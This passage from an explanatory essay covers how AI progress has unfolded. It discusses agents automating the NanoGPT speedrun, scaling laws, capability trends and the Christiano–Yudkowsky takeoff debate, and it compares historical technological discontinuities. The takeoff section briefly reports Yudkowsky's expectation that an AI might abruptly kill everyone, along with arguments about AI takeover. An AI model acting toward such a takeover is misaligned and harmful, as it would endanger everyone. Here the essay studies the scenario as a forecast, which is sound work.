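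Critics replied that companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Those systems mostly choose changes at random or by simulated evolution, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research papers and learn from its earlier experiments. He called the older methods "totally useless by comparison". They may be much weaker, but he didn't run one on the same program, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the agent's knowledge helped. About 680 of the agent's experiments led to nothing, so it clearly still relied on trial and error.

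Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial, with two agents and about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The agents competed in a separate version of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The program that needs the fewest training steps wins. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,990. Both agents borrowed heavily from proposals that human contestants had published. When the researchers told the agents to use only new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

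This resembles the early part of the human speedrun, when contestants imported nearly all their improvements. People invented something only once in their first 20 records, so the results don't show that agents can't invent, and Prime Intellect regards them as a lower bound on what agents can do. The agents also kept adding parts and rarely tried removing any, a habit that Stockfish's developers guard against. When the researchers had one agent remove parts and retune some settings, it saved about another 20 steps.

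In the main speedrun, four of the 77 records credit both an AI system and a person. METR rated none of the four as deep. They looked much like recent human records, though four are too few for a firm comparison. One of the systems found that a setting in the program had had no effect for months, which no one had noticed. More recently, BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reported that an automated system from the company Recursive had reached 77.5 seconds, compared with 79.7 for the best human program.

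### A fixed goal and a small model

A fixed goal makes the speedrun easy to measure but excludes some good ideas. In January 2025 a contestant trained the model in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. The contestant used a better tokenizer, which nearly halved the model's vocabulary. The organisers found this interesting, but it broke the rule against changing the stream of tokens. Unlike the contestants, AI developers can change their data and even their goal. They also have no agreed score for measuring whether a change has brought them closer to highly capable AI.

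It's also uncertain how well the improvements work in larger models. Jordan says some of them probably won't carry over, but he tested the October 2024 program on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual number. Matching GPT-2's performance on a reasoning test cost $233 with this program and $576 with Karpathy's version, or about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same program was roughly 3.5 times as fast as the original. The two comparisons use different tests, but they suggest that much of the gain carried over and some was lost.

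Karpathy later used many of the speedrun's improvements in nanochat, his program for building a small chatbot. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he put the cost of beating GPT-2's original score at about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper computing accounts for part of that 600-fold drop, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the improvements alone.

Even a model trained for $73 is very small by current standards. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so contestants in a two-minute training race would have little reason to keep them.

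## Did language models come from many small improvements or a few large ones?

The NanoGPT speedrun began with a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its records show how contestants improved that design, but not how much researchers gained by inventing it. Measuring that gain requires training both pre-Transformer networks and newer ones, then comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same performance.

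### Small improvements in small models

Researchers usually measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If a model needs 300 units of computation to reach a certain error with an old method and 100 with a new one, the gain is 3. In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated from hundreds of published language models that the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 amounted to a gain of about 22,000. That total could come from about 14 improvements that each halved the computation or from two that each cut it 150-fold.

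Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used *ablation* to look for the source of the factor of 22,000. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), put older parts back in one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed.

| Newer part | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|
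| rescaling the signal before each calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| a newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
| a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| a newer schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the standard type of language network before the Transformer. The gain was a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did, because the rest of it doesn't suit that engine. Swapping one old part into a new design therefore exaggerates how much the new part contributed.

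Other improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so they took rough values from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. These bring the total to only about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that matter more at large scale

The missing factor could come from *scale-dependent improvements*, whose gains grow with the size of the training run. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable error. Ten times as much computation cut the remaining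 error by about 14% in LSTMs and 19% in Transformers.

That small difference adds up as computation increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By these fits, the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its computation.

The other scale-dependent change was a 2022 correction to how developers split computation between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold.

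| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| the other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic, like METR's for the speedrun. Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. By coincidence, METR attributed the same share of the speedrun's progress to shallow and moderate ideas. The findings are compatible because the speedrun started after both large changes and stayed at one small scale, where only ordinary improvements were left to find.

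### How much to trust the total

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate depends on extending the lines another five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to almost 36,000, even with the lines fixed at a point inside the tested range. The two large changes still account for most of the progress in either case.

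The slopes also depend on how well the researchers tuned each network's settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings. They found no regular relation between size and error when they tried 4 combinations per size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and kept most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that almost nobody has studied how to scale an LSTM. A better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

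They ran no experiments on data, which may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, not the 44-fold gain that multiplication predicts. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were filtering text from the whole web with classifiers that predict which pages will improve a model. The progress in data came from years of fairly ordinary work on collecting and filtering text. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less, since these models have room to learn from poor text too.

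On the other hand, there may be more than two large changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks also grew with scale. One found a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a twentyfold advantage at only 10²⁰. The original estimate of 22,000 may be too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, because researchers with better methods also tended to use more computation.

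There is reasonably good evidence that progress in pre-training (learning to predict text) was very uneven, at least for changes to the networks themselves. The exact shares are not very reliable.

### Large gains from modest steps

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new designs than on refinements. That doesn't quite follow, because a small change to a design can have a large effect. Attention began in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, and helped them translate long sentences. In 2017, researchers at Google removed the recurrent part and built the network mainly from attention. They also used shortcut connections from image recognition and an optimiser from 2014. The new network translated better straight away and took less computation to train. Each of these steps worked at the time researchers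 took it.

In Gundlach's experiments, even a tiny Transformer beats an LSTM, so a developer who kept whatever worked best would have switched without needing to foresee that the gain would be several hundredfold in 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small models and better in large ones, and developers who test ideas only on small models would discard it.

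### Predicting a model before paying for it

Developers deal with this problem by training a series of models of different sizes instead of just one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error falls very regularly as its size, data and computation grow. Doubling the number of parameters cut the error by about 5%, as long as there was enough data. The network's shape hardly mattered, since making it much deeper and narrower, or the reverse, changed the error by only a few percent.

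A scaling law fitted to such results often has the form

L(C) = c + aCᵇ

where L is the error, C is the computation, c is the error that no amount of training can remove, and b is a negative number. Suppose c is 1.7, and the part of the error above it is 2.0 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.0 at 10²¹. A thousandfold increase halves it, so the formula predicts 0.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP, or a total error of 2.2. The developer learns this from runs that cost about a thousandth as much as the large one. In practice, several more small runs are necessary to estimate c and to check that the points lie on a smooth curve.

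OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast. Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was very accurate. Before training finished, OpenAI also recorded predictions of GPT-4's performance on programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. These were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

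Natural selection lacks this kind of foresight. The small models in such a series are useless to customers, so they aren't viable steps in Moravec's sense, but they let a developer justify an enormous expense before any model close to the final size exists. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. However, the predictions apply only to scaled-up versions of the same design, and they are predictions of a model's error, not of whether it can do the job a buyer wants.

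### A law that was wrong for two years

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use more computation. For a tenfold increase, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues repeated the exercise with over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They then tested their prediction with Chinchilla, which used about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but divided it differently between size and data.

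| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla did better on nearly everything, including a lead of more than seven points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It was also cheaper to run because it was smaller. Their formula shows what had gone wrong with Gopher:

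L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The second term is the extra error from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra error from too little text. These terms are 0.05 and 0.25 for Gopher, so the shortage of text added five times as much error as the shortage of parameters. For Chinchilla, they are 0.08 and 0.16. By the same formula, a training run that balanced model size and text could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of its computation.

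The mistake came from the small runs. Training works best if the adjustments to the network shrink towards the end, on a schedule that fits the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured the error partway through, when the adjustments were still too large. Training on less text therefore looked worse than it was, which made adding text look less useful than adding parameters. Many of their models were also very small. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other groups have since confirmed that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate.

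The wrong theory led developers to waste computation, but they didn't get stuck, because models built on it still improved with size. A better set of small runs corrected the theory's advice, much as flipping one switch at a time fixed the almost correct list of settings.

### Skills and rewards are harder to predict

A model's error is an average over billions of tokens, and its performance on a particular task can follow a different trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published attempts to predict task scores from error and found a close fit to a straight line in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the test could change the trend completely. OpenAI reports that models did worse on one reasoning task as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

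Much recent progress has come from *reinforcement learning*, a second stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. This stage follows different curves from the first. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve in which the success rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. They got stable fits only after leaving out the first 1,500 hours of chip time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most projects stop long before the ceiling appears. It finds that forecasts in mathematics are highly reliable for up to twice the computation already used, and that forecasts in coding and planning are less reliable.

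A twofold extrapolation is very small compared with the extrapolations of a thousandfold or more behind GPT-4. Developers cannot predict results nearly as far ahead for the kind of training that has recently helped most, so they have to rely more on trying things and checking the results. Checking is quick when a program can mark the answer.

### The decades when neural networks earned little

Long before scaling laws, some researchers stayed with neural networks through years of poor results. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simple networks of the time couldn't compute certain functions, such as whether an odd number of inputs are on, and interest faded. It revived in the 1980s, when researchers learned to train networks with several layers, and faded again around 2000, when rival methods with tidier mathematics often did as well or better on the small datasets available.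 In 2012 a network called AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

Researchers seem to have relied on foresight to keep developing neural networks while other methods worked better. In 2005, a company that wanted the most accurate image classifier would usually have lost accuracy by choosing a neural network. Hinton and a few others accepted the poor results because they expected large networks to do better eventually, since brains are large networks that learn.

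But neural networks had some use throughout those years. In the 1990s Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process millions of cheques a day. The networks were more like the weak citrate users in Lenski's bacteria, which had a small advantage but lost out for thousands of generations to cells that made easier gains. They needed protection from competition more than they needed a large jump past designs that worked badly. University salaries provided that protection, as did a small Canadian research programme that began funding Hinton's group in 2004.

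The researchers' expectations were also only partly right. They correctly predicted where their work would lead, but not everything it would take to get there. Hinton's group believed for years that deep networks needed a special first stage of training, layer by layer, but AlexNet did without it. AlexNet did need graphics chips designed for video games and over a million labelled photographs, neither of which came out of the researchers' plan of the 1990s.

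The other difficulty is that people remember the researchers who were right and forget others who were just as confident. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, expecting that a machine given enough hand-written facts about everyday life could learn the rest itself. He worked on it for almost four decades without reaching that point. Counting only Hinton's group makes experts' expectations look far more reliable than they were. When many groups each back a different idea for decades, the field can get past long periods of poor results even if none of the groups is good at prediction. An archive of programs helps a search in much the same way, by letting it return to designs that looked poor.

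Cheaper computing probably also made the valley shallower every year. Forethought argues that scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice as computation grows, since even a crude Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, somebody would have rediscovered deep networks in the 2010s even if Hinton had given up. The patience of a few researchers would then have affected when deep networks succeeded more than whether they did, though nobody knows how many years it saved.

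### Why capability looks smoother than the ideas behind it

Measurements of AI systems' abilities show a steadier rise than one might expect if a few ideas had produced most of the gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, and uses the gap between them to calculate the model's expected score. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because the tests share a scale, models can still be compared after one test becomes too easy. The ability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time, even though the method assumes nothing about how ability changes with time.

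Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 points in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16 or 17 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI dates the faster growth from April 2024, a few months before the first models that reason at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen at a nearly steady rate of 14 to 16 points a year.

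METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This *time horizon* was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In METR's January 2026 table, it doubles every 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and other estimates since then put the doubling time at around four months. METR rated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it says its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so the trend since then is unknown.

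Both measures hide some unevenness. Ho and colleagues found that one company's models are better at programming and another's at interpreting images, which a single number can't show. Averages over many tasks rise more smoothly than any one skill, and a line of record scores combines the releases of several competing companies. People would see a steady rise even if good ideas came rarely.

The printing press shows how this can happen. Someone has to set the type before a page can be printed, so a press saves hardly any work over a scribe for ten copies but nearly all of it for ten thousand. If customers order larger print runs each year, the press's advantage over the scribe grows without any change to the press.

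The computation used to train notable language models has grown about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, making it 19 times as large after six years even without any new algorithms. Comparing each year's models with an LSTM therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress, while comparing mixture-of-experts models with ordinary Transformers shows the same twofold gain every year, and so no progress. Most of the apparent progress then depends on how much developers spend on computers. At a roughly constant scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

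This can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in a recent year when training computation grew little, and it thinks better data is the likelier cause. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that algorithmic progress shared by all developers accounted for just over a quarter of the rise in test scores between Llama 2, a 2023 model, and GPT-4.5. The rest came from larger training runs, company-specific methods and features of individual models. Developers may also have found scale-dependent improvements mainly because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if computation stopped growing, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs. The slow progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP might therefore understate what a determined search at that scale would achieve.

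### Are language models a dead end?

Steady gains in test scores don't show that a method can reach its goal, since Dreyfus's monkey would also have made steady progress toward the moon as it climbed its tree. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* quoted LeCun, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He wants machines that learn from video and other sensor data to predict in general terms what will happen next, and that use those predictions to plan.

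One of his arguments is that if each token a language model writes has some chance of sending the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. With a risk of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Tempus had the same problem with his thousand-part watches, and stable intermediate stages solve it in both cases. A model that can run its code, notice a mistake and go back has such stages, so it loses only some recent work when it makes an error. The growth of time horizons from minutes to at least 16 hours is hard to reconcile with the claim that errors can't be undone.

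Language models also kept improving at difficult mathematics, where one might have expected them to stall. Ho and colleagues placed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, far above the ability of any model in 2025. When the tier launched that July, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

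These results refute the claim that language models can't reason through long problems, but they don't refute LeCun's point about the physical world. Mathematics and programming are ideal for reinforcement learning because a machine can check the answers, and robots still can't do most household chores.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that models are close to learning as people do. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could pick up such skills on the job, as people do. The companies might reply that even if each copy of a model could learn a skill on the job, training it once and copying it to every user is cheaper. But people do learn from far less data. A twenty-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million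 words, thousands of times fewer than the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

Sutskever, whose company is trying to build advanced AI by a different route, takes a position in between. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research to follow. On this view, making language models larger is no longer enough, though they have not failed.

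The disagreement is partly about what counts as a refinement. Unlike GPT-3, today's systems learn from rewards, interpret images and use tools, and developers added each of these abilities to a working language model. If the ability to learn on the job is added in the same way, LeCun could call it a new idea and his critics could call it another increment. LeCun's view would weaken Moravec's claim more if the missing ability required starting again with a different kind of network that performed worse than language models for years. Companies with a profitable product would have little reason to pay for that, and they couldn't use scaling laws fitted to language models to predict whether it would work.

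## Whether foresight makes progress smoother: evidence from many technologies

The abilities of language models have risen fairly steadily, although a few ideas account for much of the gain in efficiency. One possible reason for the steadiness is that developers constantly look for useful improvements and pay for them as soon as they see them. If so, foresight makes progress smoother as well as faster, and engineers should reach human-level AI with fewer sudden jumps than evolution made on the way to human intelligence. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2018 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, answered it point by point in a published online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

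### From apes to useful machines

Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet only people build nuclear power stations. If AI followed the same pattern, a system could stay nearly useless for years and then overtake everyone after a small change. Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not for technology, and that the ability to do science came as a side effect. Side effects often change abruptly. For example, a car company that works only on fuel costs may make its cars much quieter by switching to electric motors.

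AI developers want useful systems at every stage. If a general ability is very useful, they will accept a slow or expensive version, so the ability should first appear in a weak form and then improve. Christiano applied the same reasoning to funding. If a project is worth funding because its AI could take over the world, then six months earlier someone should have paid half as much for an AI that could merely transform the economy. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". The argument requires foresight, since developers have to recognise which abilities will be useful and investors have to believe them in time.

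Yudkowsky replied that many designs are of little use until they are complete. A system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than a tenth of the effect. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his suggestion that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU faced this kind of problem, and none of them evolved it.

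He also thinks that markets overlook good designs. The Go program AlphaGo used mostly known methods, but it broke the trend in computer Go because DeepMind had combined them and others had not. Humans show that a few genetic changes to an ape can produce a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could stumble on something similar.

Christiano attributed the jump in Go to DeepMind putting a large team on a problem where others had spent little. He doubted that anyone could do the same in an industry that had already invested trillions. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because any jump can be attributed to a lack of competition unless someone defines the field beforehand. The Wright brothers, for example, had few serious rivals in powered aeroplanes but many in flight generally, if balloons and airships count.

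His argument also depends on two conditions. First, there must have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up a culture, but that evolution didn't make because it wasn't selecting for that ability. Second, AI developers must not miss the equivalent changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* puts the probabilities that these conditions fail at 50% and 70%, and a commenter concluded from them that Yudkowsky was about 85% likely to be right. That calculation, 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, assumes that the conditions are independent and that any failure, however slight, makes Yudkowsky right. But if a company finds a powerful change six months late, the second condition has failed, and the result might be only a modest jump.

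### What the two sides expected

Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% it takes 23 years. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving at roughly their pace. AI might first double the speed of the whole field's progress, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that.

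Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. His reasons were partly political. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because trials and approvals take most of the time. So a lack of economic growth wouldn't prove that AI had stopped improving.

He also expected AI that improves AI to produce sudden changes, as a nuclear chain reaction does. Suppose a reactor contains 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last. After 10,000 generations there are practically none. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. The two factors differ by only 0.2%, and the factor can rise smoothly from one to the other. Enrico Fermi's team measured it while adding layers to the first reactor in 1942, and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. Crossing a threshold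 can therefore have sudden effects and still be predictable to someone who measures the right quantity.

Some of Christiano's nearer-term expectations have held up well. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and enormous investment before any takeover. Coding assistants have since improved over many releases, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky said his more confident predictions were about what happens after AI gets well beyond human level, so smooth progress before then doesn't refute them.

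### Counting jumps in years

The two men were arguing partly about what is normal for technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected evidence on this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group measured each advance by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

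Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to explosives. They counted a jump as "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. They used this test because almost any new point will look surprising in sparse or noisy data.

| | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Robust jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
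| number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

On average, the robust jumps of over 100 years made up 14% of the total progress in a trend.

The researchers were looking for jumps, so these figures exaggerate how common they are. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, people sent in about ninety suggestions, some for a cash reward, and the team had not finished investigating around fifty of them. The team also chose measures for which it could find data. The 32% share of trends with a robust jump of over 100 years is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. In a separate sample of 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 with big jumps. It guesses that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and says even this may be too high.

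The speed of crossing the Atlantic made one of the clearest jumps. By 1909 the fastest liners averaged about 26 knots, and the record had been rising by roughly 0.22 knots a year for decades. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at 106 knots, which AI Impacts estimates was 351 years ahead of that trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, no faster than the best liner of 1909. When planes gained the range, the Atlantic speed record rose at once by all the speed they had gained since then. Small improvements can therefore produce a large jump in usefulness if a design must pass some minimum before anyone can use it. Moravec's customers set such a minimum when they insisted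 that a robot go six months between missteps.

Chess programs improved much more evenly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. Programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to better than any person, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. In 2006 the top program's rating reached 2902, compared with 2851 for Garry Kasparov. A lead of 51 points means an expected score of about 57%, so programs passed the best human without a large jump. Programmers had aimed directly at playing strength throughout, and Christiano expects smooth gains under that condition.

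AlexNet doesn't count as a large jump either. The winning error rate in its image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 15.3% with AlexNet in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, the last drop would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet came a little over three years early. This estimate is shaky because the earlier rate is based on only two results.

The assumed shape of a trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. If their growth was speeding up towards a limit in the 1860s, as the data on British warships suggest, it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

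### Jumps that planners helped to cause

Foresight can also make progress more sudden. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives improved from half the power of TNT to about twice its power per unit weight. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this jump is different from the start of a chain reaction, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's comparison.

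Physicists mostly came to believe that a nuclear bomb was plausible around 1939. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the size of the jump over earlier explosives may have attracted the funding. A government has little reason to spend a small sum each year if nothing will work until it has spent a huge one. The United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 dollars within a few years, relying on a prediction from physics without which nobody would have built the factories.

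The size of the jump also depends on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The estimates are rough and leave out the casing and fuse of ordinary bombs, but they show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. This fits Christiano's view, since buyers usually care about what they get for their money. But generals also cared that a single aircraft could destroy a city, and that ability arrived suddenly.

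New York's George Washington Bridge, another of the ten events, also owed its jump partly to theory. Its main span of 3,500 feet, finished in 1931, was nearly twice the previous record. A new theory implied that the weight of a long deck would help to hold it steady, so the designer, Othmar Ammann, left out the heavy trusses that engineers had usually used to stiffen long suspension bridges. Other engineers then used the same theory to design a much lighter bridge at Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, although nobody had tested the theory on a deck that light. The bridge shook itself apart in a moderate wind in 1940.

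A wrong prediction can also delay progress, which then comes in a jump. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers tried ceramics instead of metal alloys and found one that worked at around that limit. The next year a related material worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The theory didn't prevent researchers from testing ceramics earlier, but it gave them little reason to.

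Grace found one pattern that favours Christiano's view. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22, which included trends in overall results, averaged 0.7. If buyers mostly want cheap transport, a ship can be much larger than earlier ones without giving them much more of what they want. But only three of the trends measured value after costs, and those were the hardest to measure. Grace also left open whether trends become smoother when people put more effort into improving them, so the study doesn't settle the main point in dispute.

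### Science as a map for inventors

Patents offer a larger sample and a more direct test of foresight. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a Map in Technological Search*, asked when scientific knowledge helps inventors most. They studied about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990 and measured each invention's success by how often later patents cited it. They treated a patent's citations to scientific papers as a sign that its inventors had used science.

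They also needed a measure of how strongly an invention's parts affect each other. The patent office files each patent under several narrow categories of technology, which Fleming and Sorenson treated as its parts. They assumed a category was easy to combine if inventors had already combined it with many others. They scored each category by dividing the number of other categories it had appeared alongside by the number of earlier patents in it. For example, a category with 100 earlier patents scores 0.5 if it had appeared alongside 50 other categories and 0.05 if it had appeared alongside only five. Their measure for the whole invention is the number of parts divided by the sum of their scores. It is 2 for an invention with two parts that each score 0.5, and 20 if each part scores 0.05.

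Patents that cited science had little or no advantage when the parts were easy to combine, but the advantage grew with the difficulty of combining them. This fits the mathematics of search, where knowing how the parts fit together helps most if they interact. Fleming and Sorenson also suggested that a theory encourages inventors to keep going after early failures, which would help them get through worse designs to reach a better one.

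The study is observational, and teams that read scientific papers may also have more money or skill. The patent record leaves out most failures, including inventions that a bad theory ruined. It also measures how useful an invention became, not whether progress arrived evenly. Still, if AI systems consist of strongly interacting parts, theory should help their designers more than it helps people improving simpler products.

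### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

The Wright brothers had a theory of wings too, but it was wrong. In 1901 their second glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. Testing each full-size design meant building a glider and taking it from Ohio to the windy coast of North Carolina, so they could try about one a year.

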